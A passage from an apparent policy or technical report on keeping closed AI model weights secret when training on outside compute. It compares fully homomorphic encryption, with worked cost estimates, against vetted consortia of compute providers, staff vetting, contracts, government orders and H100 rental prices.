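Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets one contributor train a model without being able to read it. The developer encrypts the starting weights and the training text, the contributor's machine computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the developer can decrypt the result. Multiparty computation fails if the computers' owners collude, and it needs heavy traffic between them. FHE avoids both problems, but each calculation takes far more computation.

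### How CKKS works

Most recent research on encrypted neural networks uses a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It computes on approximate real numbers, which suits neural networks because they tolerate small errors.

A simplified version with small numbers shows the main steps. All arithmetic keeps only the last six digits, and the developer's secret key is s = 317. To encrypt 7, the developer multiplies it by 100 and adds a small random error, here 2, to get 702. The developer then picks a random number a and computes

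b = 702 − a × s

The ciphertext, or encrypted number, is the pair (a, b). Anyone who knows s can recover 702 by computing a × s + b. To anyone else, b looks random.

| | a | b | a × s + b | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 42,911 | 397,915 | 702 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 18,260 | 212,079 | 499 | 4.99 |
| sum | 61,171 | 609,994 | 1,201 | 12.01 |

The contributor gets the last row by adding the two pairs, without knowing s.

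Multiplication is harder because it uses up digits. The hidden product is 702 × 499 = 350,298, and its scale has grown from 100 to 10,000. The contributor divides by 100 to restore the scale, which leaves about 3,503, representing 35.03, but also cuts the available digits from six to four. Multiplying by 2, stored as 200, would now give 700,600, which doesn't fit. Real ciphertexts start with hundreds of digits, and *TurboFHE* (2026) explains that the number of multiplications still possible is roughly proportional to the number of digits left. A calculation's depth is its longest chain of multiplications.

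When a ciphertext has no room for more multiplications, the contributor refreshes it with a procedure called bootstrapping. The developer supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the contributor uses it to carry out an approximate version of the decryption formula without seeing the answer. This produces a new ciphertext for the same number, with room for more multiplications. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup that allowed nine multiplications before bootstrapping, and bootstrapping took more than 100 times as long as one multiplication. In CKKS, bootstrapping doesn't remove the errors that have built up, so a long calculation still loses precision.

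In the real scheme, a and s are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients. Finding s would require solving the ring learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. Each ciphertext also holds a list of numbers, often 32,768 of them. The contributor can add or multiply two lists entry by entry, or rotate a list, which shifts its entries to new positions. Multiplying matrices takes many rotations. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports that rotations account for more than half the computation in running an encrypted network.

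### Why one machine is enough

The developer holds the only decryption key. The contributor gets ciphertexts and evaluation keys, which allow computation on the ciphertexts but not decryption. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) describes a system of this kind in which the training examples, weights, activations, gradients and optimiser state all stay encrypted.

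An interposer on the contributor's memory would record only ciphertexts, and a thousand colluding contributors could decrypt no more than one could. If the mathematics holds, FHE would keep the weights secret even from an SL5 attacker who owned every machine in the run. That attacker would do better to try to steal the developer's key. In Mihara's system, however, the contributor can still see the architecture, the batch schedule and the training settings.

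FHE also works well with low-communication training, because a central machine could average the contributors' encrypted updates without decrypting them. Ciphertexts are large, though. *Does Fully Homomorphic Encryption Need Compute Acceleration?* (2021) gives an example of a 73.4 MB ciphertext that can hold 65,536 numbers. That is 1,120 bytes per number, compared with two in ordinary training. A contributor can shrink a ciphertext before sending it by giving up most of the further multiplications it could support. By the same calculation, a ciphertext that can support almost no more multiplications takes 64 bytes per number, so an update for a model with 1.2 billion weights would be about 77 GB. Sending it over a 1 gigabit line takes ten minutes, far less time than the training itself would need.

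### Why training is harder than inference

Most FHE demonstrations with large language models have involved inference. *Cerium* (2025), for example, reports running Llama 3 8B on an encrypted prompt and producing the first token in 43 seconds. In these demonstrations, the server can normally read the weights, and only the user's text is encrypted. Training a closed model on a contributor's machine is harder.

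**Both matrices in each multiplication are encrypted.** Rho and colleagues multiplied an encrypted 128 × 768 matrix by a 768 × 768 matrix. This took 0.275 seconds when the second matrix was unencrypted and 1.259 seconds when it was encrypted.

**The backward pass adds multiplicative depth.** In *ReBoot*, Pirillo and Colombo (2025) count two successive multiplications in the forward pass of a simple one-layer block and four more in its backward pass and weight update. In ordinary backpropagation, this chain of multiplications gets longer with every layer. *ReBoot* shortens it by giving each block its own small classifier and error signal, so gradients never travel between blocks. Developers don't normally train language models this way.

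Inference can start from the same clean weights every time, but each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Errors therefore carry over, and the contributor has to keep refreshing the encrypted weights, a process called bootstrapping. Pirillo and Colombo found that precision fell sharply after the first bootstrapping and then levelled off. Bootstrapping took up to 86% of the time for each training step.

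**Polynomials have to replace other functions.** CKKS, like MPC, builds everything from additions and multiplications, so the contributor has to approximate maxima, divisions and square roots. Encrypted training therefore follows an approximation of the true gradient, as *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) points out. Rho and colleagues replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which needs no division or maximum. This cut the time to compute one set of attention scores from 8.99 seconds to 1.44 seconds. AdamW's inverse square roots are also slow to compute. When Rho and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the optimiser took 253 of the 424 seconds in each step.

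Each polynomial approximation is accurate only within a certain range. A developer can measure the range of values in a finished model before choosing the polynomials, but the values drift during training. In one of Mihara's tests, some activations went beyond the range that bootstrapping could safely handle, and the errors grew. The contributor can't see when this happens, but the developer can find out by decrypting a checkpoint.

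### What researchers have trained

The earliest encrypted training runs used tiny networks, often with weak security. Pirillo and Colombo list a 2019 system by Nandakumar and colleagues that recognised shrunken images of handwritten digits with 96% accuracy, but its encryption provided far less than 80 bits of security. The usual standard today is 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Some other systems used TFHE, a scheme that handles functions such as comparisons exactly but can't pack many numbers into one ciphertext. One took 28 minutes to run a single training step on a network with one neuron per layer.

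*ReBoot* was the first system to train a whole network under CKKS without help from the key's owner during training. Its smallest network has fewer than 7,000 weights. One step took 190 seconds on a workstation with two server processors, and training used up to 76 GB of memory. Pirillo and Colombo measured 94.6% accuracy on handwritten digits in an unencrypted simulation, after checking on the same network that encrypted and unencrypted training gave matching results.

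Mihara trained a network of the same design on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Ten passes through 4,800 images took 49 minutes, and the network reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% for an unencrypted copy. Mihara warns against ranking the two systems by speed, partly because the released version of *ReBoot* missed Mihara's security threshold. Without encryption, the same training would take about two billion operations, which the card could do in well under a second.

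Progress on deeper image networks has been slower. *Training TFHE-Based Neural Networks with Approximated Floating-Point Arithmetic* reports the first fully encrypted training of a small convolutional network under TFHE. For larger networks, the researchers simulated the encrypted arithmetic on unencrypted numbers because encrypted training would have taken too long.

Other researchers start from a trained model and encrypt only part of the work. *HETAL* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained only a new final layer on a client's encrypted data. Training took 9 to 57 minutes on five standard datasets and matched the accuracy of unencrypted training.

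Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer transformer with about 12 million weights, based on its stated dimensions and excluding embeddings. They encrypted the user's data and a small LoRA adapter under the user's key, but left the original weights unencrypted. One example of 128 tokens took 61 seconds on one RTX 4090. On eight cards, one pass through the training data took between 7.1 hours for one of the smaller tasks and 202 hours for the largest. The average score on six language tasks was 0.662, compared with 0.677 for the same design without encryption and 0.707 for ordinary full fine-tuning.

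*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same model and training method but reorganised the encrypted calculations by packing several examples together and folding some nonlinear functions into bootstrapping. A batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, which the paper describes as eight times faster than the earlier system. But at the speed Rho and colleagues reported, 16 examples would take about 980 seconds on one card, so much of the eightfold difference may come from different hardware or software.

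*HE-LoRA* applied the method of Rho and colleagues to detecting network intrusions. After encrypted training on 45,056 samples, the model was 70% accurate, while the unencrypted version reached 99.85%. Good accuracy on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

| Work | Model | What was encrypted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirillo and Colombo | under 7,000 weights | data and all weights | 190 seconds per step |
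| Mihara | under 7,000 weights | data and all weights | 49 minutes for 1,000 steps |
| *HETAL* | new final layer | client's data | 9 to 57 minutes |
| Rho and colleagues | 12 million weights | data and adapter | 61 seconds per example |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 million weights | data and adapter | 650 seconds per 16 examples |

In all of these systems, the owner of the training data held the key. For the transformers, the researchers imagined a customer with private data and a server run by the model's owner. A developer with a closed model has the opposite problem, because it must hide the weights from the contributor's server. Rho and colleagues say their design doesn't address the theft of model weights.

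The design could still help a developer who fine-tunes a public model. The developer would take the customer's role and keep the key, and the contributor would see the public weights but not the adapter or the data. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) shows a version of this for Llama 3.2 1B. Remote workers do most of the computing with the public weights, while the data's owner coordinates the training and does the rest. This is the only example here with a billion-weight model, and none of the model's original weights were secret.

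### From one matrix product to a billion weights

Nobody appears to have trained a language model from scratch with encrypted weights, but we can make a rough estimate from measurements of single operations. We use the same model as in the estimate for MPC, with 1.2 billion weights, 24 layers, a width of 2,048 and 24 billion training tokens. Without encryption, an ordinary eight-GPU server could train it in about a day. At six operations per weight per token, training takes about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations.

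*Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) has the fastest results for multiplying large encrypted matrices. An encrypted matrix is a pair of ordinary matrices, A and B, just as an encrypted number is a pair (a, b). Multiplying two such pairs takes four ordinary matrix products, plus some work to put the result back into the usual form. Standard software can do those products at full speed only once each large number is split into three parts, which raises the total to 12 products.

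On one processor thread, Bae and colleagues multiplied two encrypted matrices of 16,384 × 16,384 numbers in 1,710 seconds. That is 2 × 16,384³ useful operations, or 5.1 billion per second. At this rate, the training run would take

1.7 × 10²⁰ / 5.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or more than 1,000 years. GPUs would be much faster. The paper puts the slowdown at 4 to 12 times, but with both matrices encrypted and all the extra steps included, its timings imply about 16 times. That is relative to double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number. An Nvidia H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the method ran equally well on GPUs, the matrix products would therefore take about 16 × 15 = 240 times as long as in ordinary training, or eight months.

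**Bootstrapping.** Bae and colleagues get their speed by working with ciphertexts that have little room left, so the results soon need refreshing. Suppose the contributor refreshes only the 8,192 numbers in the widest part of each layer, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. That makes

24 × 8,192 × 2 = 393,216 numbers per token

or 12 full ciphertexts of 32,768 numbers. *Cerium* reports the first CKKS bootstrapping in under 10 milliseconds, at 7.5. Twelve of them take 90 milliseconds, and 24 billion tokens would take 68 years. This assumes that each of *Cerium*'s ciphertexts holds 32,768 numbers and that its GPUs are comparable to the eight in the ordinary server.

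The transformer built by Rho and colleagues provides a check against a complete system. When they fine-tuned all its weights, every weight update was encrypted. The two layers took 169 seconds per example on one card, excluding the optimiser, which is about 54 million useful operations per second. At the same rate, eight such cards would need about 12,600 years for the billion-weight model.

| Basis of the estimate | Time for the run | Slowdown |
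|---|---|---|
| ordinary training on eight GPUs | 1 day | 1 |
| encrypted matrix products only | 8 months | 240 |
| bootstrapping only | 68 years | 25,000 |
| scaled up from full fine-tuning | 12,600 years | 4.6 million |

The last figure overstates the gap for the best current technology, because an RTX 4090 is several times slower than a data-centre GPU, that experiment used small matrices, and software has improved since 2024. The bootstrapping figure understates it, because it leaves out attention, normalisation and the optimiser, and because many functions need more than one refresh. The true gap is probably between four and seven orders of magnitude, and five seems a reasonable guess.

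Two more assumptions favour encryption. The first is that encrypted multiplication stays as efficient at the model's width of 2,048, which is half that of the smallest matrices Bae and colleagues tested. Smaller matrices can be much less efficient. *Fast Batch Matrix Multiplication in Ciphertexts* (Cheon, Kang and Lee, 2025) reports a method 29 times faster than the previous one, but it still took 7.5 seconds to multiply a 64 × 2,048 matrix by a 2,048 × 2,048 one, or only about 72 million useful operations per second. The second assumption is that the precision is sufficient. The results from Bae and colleagues were accurate to just eight or nine bits, and nobody knows whether a large language model would learn properly with errors of that size at every layer.

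The premise that cryptography costs too much is therefore true of FHE by a wide margin, at least for pretraining. With a 25,000-fold slowdown, outside compute would save money only if it cost less than 1/25,000 as much as the developer's own.

### What faster hardware could change

GPUs have already made encrypted computing much faster. Mihara ran the same 100 training steps in 14,268 seconds on a CPU and 293 seconds on a GPU, almost 49 times faster. Better methods also help. Park's *Ciphertext-Ciphertext Matrix Multiplication*, from May 2025, reported multiplying two encrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 85.2 seconds on one thread. The final version of Bae and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, reports 41.2 seconds for matrices of the same size. If speed kept doubling every year, a 25,000-fold gap would take more than 14 years to close, and longer if ordinary training also got faster.

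Several companies and research groups are designing chips specifically for FHE. Intel demonstrated one, called Heracles, in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that it runs FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon. Those figures come from Intel and compare the chip with an ordinary processor, so they can't be multiplied by the GPU gains already included in the estimate above. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes the chip as a proof of concept that accelerates only certain calculations.

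*Cerium* offers a more useful comparison, finding that current GPUs can come within a factor of 4.4 of the best FHE chip designs. A 4.4-fold speedup would cut the 68 years of bootstrapping to about 15. Chip makers could also improve GPUs. *FHECore* (2026) proposes adding a unit for the modular arithmetic in FHE, which would make complete encrypted workloads 2.12 times faster and add 2.4% to the area of an A100. This is a design study, so contributors would have to wait for someone to build the unit.

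Memory is another obstacle. At 1,120 bytes per number, the weights and optimiser averages of the 1.2-billion-weight model would fill about 4 TB, more than an eight-GPU server can keep on its GPUs. The contributor could store them in smaller ciphertexts, but would then have to refresh them before use. A newer scheme called GL multiplies matrices directly, which CKKS can't do. However, according to *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026), a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models. The paper's system needs less, but it is for inference, not training.

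Better chips might therefore gain one order of magnitude over well-written GPU software, leaving a gap of at least three orders of magnitude. Requiring dedicated chips would also remove much of the reason to use outside compute, since the spare machines in universities, small firms and homes don't have them.

### Checking the contributor's work

Encryption keeps the contributor from reading the weights, but it doesn't prove that the contributor did the training. Rho et al., Zhang et al. and Mihara et al. all assume a semi-honest server, as most MPC training systems do. A dishonest contributor could skip steps, train on the wrong text or return the original weights with a little noise added. Anyone can also change a ciphertext without decrypting it. In the toy example, adding 100 to b turns an encrypted 7 into an encrypted 8.

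The developer can catch some of this by decrypting an update and testing whether it lowers the loss, as Covenant-72B's validator did with readable updates. It could also give two contributors the same job and compare their results without decrypting them. This is possible because encrypted training can be exactly repeatable. When Mihara ran one bootstrapping operation on a CPU and a GPU, every part of the two ciphertexts matched. However, duplicating jobs would double the computation and wouldn't catch two contributors who cheated in the same way.

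Mihara warns that accuracy figures and other diagnostics the developer decrypts shouldn't reach the server. A contributor who could submit altered ciphertexts and learn how they decrypted might be able to work out the weights, or even the key.

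## Consortia of vetted compute providers

Cryptography can hide weights from a machine's owner, but it makes pretraining at least hundreds of times slower. Confidential computing is much faster, but an owner with cheap equipment can defeat it. A developer that still wants to use outside machines therefore has to be selective about who owns them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes similar advice from the researchers who developed WireTap, one of the 2025 attacks on Intel's hardware. For networks that let anyone run a node, they recommend "requiring further permissions to obtain trusted status".

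A permissioned consortium follows this advice by admitting only compute providers that are identified, checked and contractually bound. The argument's last premise, that compute from vetted owners is no longer untrusted, is true almost by definition. The practical questions are whether vetting can make outside providers safe enough for a closed model, and how many of them a developer could use.

### The controls

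| Control | What the developer gets | What it doesn't do |
|---|---|---|
| identity checks | a known owner in a known country, who can't easily enrol twice | show who enters the server room |
| contracts and liability | a duty to protect the weights, and someone to sue | bring back a stolen copy |
| site audits | evidence of locks, cameras and access records | cover the days between visits |
| staff vetting | fewer employees with an obvious reason to steal | detect someone who takes a bribe later |
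| approved hardware | attestation from chips on the developer's list | withstand a skilled physical attack |
| expulsion | no further weights for that provider | erase the weights it already has |

The draft SL5 standard includes several of these controls. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to review suppliers for foreign ownership and influence, and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example by checking that the host computer can't read protected memory. Contractors must also pass their security terms on to subcontractors. This matters for small hosting companies, which often keep their servers in a building that another company owns and guards. The developer's contract would be with the hosting company, but the landlord's staff could reach the machines.

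The organiser and members of a joint training project have to trust each other. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that members rely on the organiser to send them safe code and admit only trustworthy members. The organiser relies on the members not to tamper with the training and to protect the model's intellectual property.

### Renting several clouds

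Developers of closed models already put their weights on other companies' machines. OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic buys it from Amazon and Google. One training run can also span several clusters. OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 this way, according to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. The page also quotes a description of Microsoft's Azure cloud running a single job across several regions.

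Renting from a large cloud company is hard to distinguish sharply from using a consortium. In both cases, the developer signs contracts with identified companies and relies on them to control their buildings and staff. The differences are the number of companies and how much each could lose. A large cloud company can set aside whole buildings for one customer, and it has far more to lose from a theft than a small host with a few racks in a shared room.

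A consortium of three large clouds would therefore be much like the arrangements closed developers already have, with a common set of rules. With fifty small hosts, it would be more like the open networks, except that the developer would know who each host is.

### Who held the weights in earlier projects

Lidin and colleagues describe INTELLECT-1 as a permissioned run, but its organiser, Prime Intellect, doesn't seem to have been very strict about who could join. Its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute, at first through the company's own platform. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 independent providers, with up to 14 nodes running at once. Some were companies, such as Hugging Face and Hyperbolic, but others appear only under names like "@skre_0" and "washout_segment_0b". Prime Intellect may have known who these people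 were, but the report mentions no site audits or staff vetting.

Every node held the whole model, which a new node downloaded from an existing one in 30 to 60 minutes. The nodes communicated over an encrypted private network, so outsiders could not read the traffic, but every member had a readable copy of the model. The software expelled any node that sent no signal for six seconds. This kept the run going after a crash, but the expelled node's owner could keep the weights. This was not a problem for Prime Intellect because it released both the finished model and the intermediate checkpoints.

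Organisers of open runs seem to have restricted access mainly to make training reliable. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to start its Psyche network, which trains Consilience, with approved participants and open it up later. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which only trusted central machines computed weight updates, while untrusted ones generated answers. This stopped strangers from corrupting the updates directly, but they still received the weights. Epoch AI doesn't expect problems of trust and coordination to stop large decentralised runs from finishing, but this doesn't imply that such runs could keep a model secret.

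MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project, is a better example of rivals working together under strict terms. Ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, trained a shared model to predict the properties and biological activity of molecules. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that each company kept its data on its own servers and exchanged only secure updates to the model's parameters. The data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. All ten companies' models improved modestly. The gap between their scores and a perfect score shrank by 4% on one measure and 2% on another. Closing 4% of the gap would raise a score of 0.70 out of 1 to 0.712.

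But MELLODDY's members were protecting their data from one another, and they were all supposed to benefit from the model. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* explains that in this kind of training, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data. The members could presumably read the shared weights. The project shows that ten competitors can agree on software and rules for joint training, but it provides little evidence about whether a provider would protect a model that it has no right to use.

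Eli Lilly's TuneLab is closer to the closed-model case because one company owns the models. Lilly gives other companies access to some of its machine-learning tools and in return trains those tools on their data. However, Lilly couldn't get that data elsewhere. A compute provider contributes only machines, so a developer can replace a provider it doesn't trust more easily than Lilly could replace a partner's data.

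Training across a few distant sites is also becoming practical. Suppose a developer trained a model of 32 billion weights at two sites on different continents, joined by a 25 gigabit per second link. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 64 GB, which the link could carry in about 20 seconds. Who can read the weights depends on who operates the sites, not on the distance between them. If the developer operates both, no outsider needs access. If a hosting company operates one, its staff could get the same access to the weights as a cloud company's staff could.

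### The risk from fifty providers

Vetting should make each provider less likely to leak the weights, but the total risk still grows with the number of providers, as it does in an open network. Suppose a consortium has 50 providers, and each independently has a 1% chance of losing the weights during the run. The chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

The table shows how this changes with the number of providers and the risk at each one.

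| Risk per provider | 3 providers | 10 providers | 50 providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |

To keep the total risk of theft below 5% with 50 providers, the developer would have to reduce each provider's risk to about 0.1%. This would be very hard to verify. Even if 3,000 providers had each completed a run without a theft, the developer could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk per provider was below about 0.1%. Nobody has a track record like that, and thefts can go unnoticed. The 1% figure is also only an assumption.

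Extra providers help a developer catch wrong results but make a leak of the weights more likely. If two providers do the same job, and each independently has a 1% chance of cheating, both will cheat only once in 10,000 times, so comparing their answers will catch nearly all the cheating. But if each also has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, using two providers instead of one raises the chance of a leak to about 2%.

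The 39% figure depends on the losses being independent, which they wouldn't be, because providers in the same consortium would run the same training program and often use the same processors. If half of each provider's 1% risk came from a shared flaw that would expose all of them at once, the chance of at least one loss would be about 23%. If all the risk were shared, it would be 1%. The chance can't exceed 50%, the sum of the individual risks, however the risks are related.

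In practice, a shared flaw is likely to raise each provider's risk. These figures make shared flaws look helpful only because they hold that risk at 1%. When researchers published TEE.fail, theft became easier at every site with an affected processor, so fifty providers with the same hardware would all have become riskier at the same time.

Criminal groups would also look for the provider with the weakest security or a technician in debt. Suppose 49 providers each have a 0.1% risk of a loss and a fiftieth has a 10% risk. The chance of at least one loss is about 14%, and removing the weak provider cuts it to about 5%. Vetting is therefore most valuable when it identifies the weakest provider, though a consortium short of chips may be tempted to keep that provider anyway.

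### Vetting the people

An honest company can still employ someone who steals. Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure, with obligations that increase at each level.

| Level | Main obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | a standard non-disclosure agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
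| SenL-3 | reporting contacts with foreigners; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | interviews with the employee and their references; giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | special rules for people with custody of the weights; intensive monitoring; restrictions after leaving the job |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's background form for security clearances. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms unescorted, but anyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs a SenL-5 escort. Two authorised people must be in the rooms at all times.

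This would take a lot of people. Having two of them present around the clock requires

2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4

full-time workers, so at least nine per site, before allowing for holidays or illness. Two sites would need 18 people and fifty would need 450. RAND's measures for SL3, a lower level, allow at most 20 people who can copy the weights. Being able to touch an encrypted server isn't quite the same as being able to copy what is on it, but TEE.fail showed that the two can be uncomfortably close.

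Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough for SL5, even for a single company. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but say that such vetting is "inherently limited". A company can check criminal records and call references, but it generally can't ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has been meeting foreign agents. Developers may therefore need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing information, or new legal powers. The draft lists this as an open question.

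Staff vetting may not stop attackers with a state's resources, who can plant an employee years in advance. Ordinary screening and a rule that nobody works alone should be more effective against the criminal groups at SL3. But a consortium makes consistent screening harder, because many companies would carry it out under different countries' laws on what employers may ask, and the developer might see only the results.

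### What a contract can recover

A contract is most useful before a theft, because a provider that would have to pay for losing the weights has a reason to spend money on guards and to watch its own staff. The developer could strengthen that incentive by asking for a large deposit.

After a theft, a court can award damages and order people within its reach to stop using the stolen model. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act allows both, along with exemplary damages of up to twice the original award if the theft was wilful and malicious. But a court order cannot make the weights secret again once they are public, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey one.

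The provider's wealth also limits the damages a developer can recover. If the model cost $500 million to train and the provider is worth $20 million, the developer could recover at most 4% of the cost, unless the provider is insured for more. Many hosting contracts cap liability at a much lower amount.

The developer would also have to prove which provider lost the weights. In DiLoCo, all sites start each round with identical weights, so the developer could not tell from a stolen copy which site it came from. Access records might be enough to identify the source among three providers, but probably not among fifty. The contract could make all members jointly liable, but careful providers would have little reason to accept responsibility for careless ones.

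### Orders from governments

A government can legally force a provider to hand over data. The Ritual essay cites US national security letters, whose recipients must hand over records and may not tell the customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, so secret demands on technology companies are routine. The letters cover customer and transaction records rather than the contents of files, so obtaining a model's weights would probably take a different kind of order.

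Confidential computing makes such an order harder to carry out, because the provider can't simply copy the memory. But the provider still controls the software around the protected area. The essay describes an attack called BadAML, which uses the hardware description that a host gives a virtual machine at startup. This description can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs with access to its protected memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. A cloud company acting under an order could try the attack without opening a server. Including the hardware description in the attested fingerprint would help the developer detect the attack, but according to the essay, Google doesn't publish signed values to check the description against.

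Legal orders are a clear case where providers' risks aren't independent. Fifty providers in one country all answer to the same government, which could send each of them the same order. Spreading them across five countries, as in INTELLECT-1, gives five governments a chance to demand the weights. If every site holds the whole model, one successful demand is enough to expose it. The essay therefore says that using several countries doesn't solve the problem unless the developer also splits the secret, for instance with multiparty computation. Multiparty computation would be far too slow for pretraining.

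A provider in the developer's own country adds less legal risk than a foreign one, because the government there can already make demands of the developer. It still adds some, because the developer might never hear about an order sent to its provider. A developer worried about legal compulsion should therefore prefer a few sites in its own country, which conflicts with gathering spare machines from around the world.

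### A few large sites with attested hardware

The most promising consortium would consist of two or three large data centres. The developer would have dedicated rooms at each, run its own key broker and accept only confidential GPUs with a valid custody proof. Guo and colleagues describe how the machines could check one another:

1. Each machine creates a temporary signing key and gets an attestation report that includes it.
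2. The machine puts the report into the certificate it uses for encrypted connections.
3. Before exchanging any weights or updates, the machines at both ends check each other's reports against a list of approved software and settings.

This hides the weights from the site's administrators as long as the hardware protection isn't broken. In a small test with image classifiers on ordinary processors, adding the protection and integrity checks to the training data reduced throughput by 5%. That is weak evidence about the slowdown for a large language model on GPUs, but the procedure doesn't depend on the model's size.

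As in any guarded cloud, the hardware would stop an administrator who controls only the software, and the guards would make a physical attack difficult. If nobody could enter the room alone, a technician who wanted to attack the hardware with an interposer would also have to do so in front of a colleague.

Such a consortium could plausibly reach SL3 if hardware protection is accepted as preventing the provider from obtaining the weights. This is not certain, because ten professionals with $1 million could afford a large bribe, perhaps to two technicians on the same shift. SL4 seems unachievable, since RAND calls for excluding third parties from the room entirely and tightly limiting the data that leaves it. At SL5, every site would have to meet the full draft standard, and the requirement to keep each weight enclave in one facility would preclude today's distributed training methods.

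Dividing the model among the sites wouldn't do much to change this. With three sites, each would hold about a third of the weights, and RAND thought even a quarter might provide dangerous capabilities. Fifty sites could hold 2% each, but the developer would then have to vet fifty sets of staff and prevent them from pooling their pieces.

A developer can therefore trust a carefully vetted provider in a way it can't trust an anonymous contributor. The provider still owns the machines, but closed developers already train on machines like these, so a closed model doesn't have to stay on its developer's own hardware. For now, though, the outside owners that could plausibly protect a closed model are mostly large data-centre companies. The universities, small hosts and individuals who make up the open networks would rarely qualify.

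## Whether cheap distributed compute stays cheap once it is protected

A developer that found outside owners it could trust would still have to check whether their machines saved money. A GPU at half price saves money only if it does more than half as much useful work as a full-price one. Hiding the weights and training over slow connections both reduce how much useful work a GPU does.

### The break-even price

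Suppose a GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour) costs D in a data centre and d on outside machines. Confidential computing wastes a share c of the outside GPU's work, and low-communication training wastes a share l of the rest. The outside GPU is cheaper only if

d < D × (1 − c) × (1 − l)

This is the earlier condition, k × p < 1, with the slowdown split into its causes. If confidential computing reduces useful work by 20%, which is within the range measured on single servers, and low-communication training reduces it by 15%, the outside GPU does 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% as much useful work. It therefore has to be more than 32% cheaper to save money.

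The 15% figure is optimistic for a large network. Epoch AI's figures, given earlier, imply a loss of about a third for eight sites and, by a naive calculation, five sixths for 10,000. The table applies the rule to an NVIDIA H100 that costs $2.74 an hour in a data centre, a price explained below.

| Case | Useful work left | Outside price must be below |
|---|---|---|
| writing answers for reinforcement learning, 8% loss | 92% | $2.52 |
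| 20% and 15% losses | 68% | $1.86 |
| 20% loss, eight sites | 53% | $1.46 |
| 20% loss, 10,000 sites | 13% | $0.37 |
| cryptography that slows training 100 times | 1% | $0.03 |

The first row assumes an 8% loss, the upper end of the 4 to 8% range that *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports for H100s generating text in confidential mode. It includes no loss from low-communication training, because contributors' computers only generate answers.

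Cryptography would be too expensive even if it slowed training by only 100 times, which is less than the estimates for either kind of cryptography in pretraining. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity alone costs nearly 6 cents an hour. That is twice the maximum price at this slowdown, so the owner would lose money even if the GPU itself were free.

A developer that planned to use confidential computing in its data centre anyway would lose the 20% both there and on outside machines. That loss would then not affect the comparison, so outside machines would need to be only 15% cheaper.

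### What an H100 costs in late 2026

The H100 is a good basis for comparison because marketplaces, specialist clouds and large clouds all rent it out, and it has a confidential mode. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article for the decentralised marketplace Akash, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour.

overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects daily figures from Vast.ai and RunPod, marketplaces where many owners offer machines. For specialist clouds, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals and a median of advertised prices. CoreWeave, one of the largest specialist clouds, publishes its own price list.

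Few providers publish prices both with and without confidential mode. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace*, for example, rents only confidential machines. Microsoft Azure charges the same for both in its East US 2 region, according to CloudPrice's copies of Azure's prices (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* and *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*). Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of 98 cents per H100-hour, plus small charges for processor cores and memory.

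| Provider | Ordinary H100 | Confidential H100 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, typical offer | $2.84 | not listed | 14 November 2026 |
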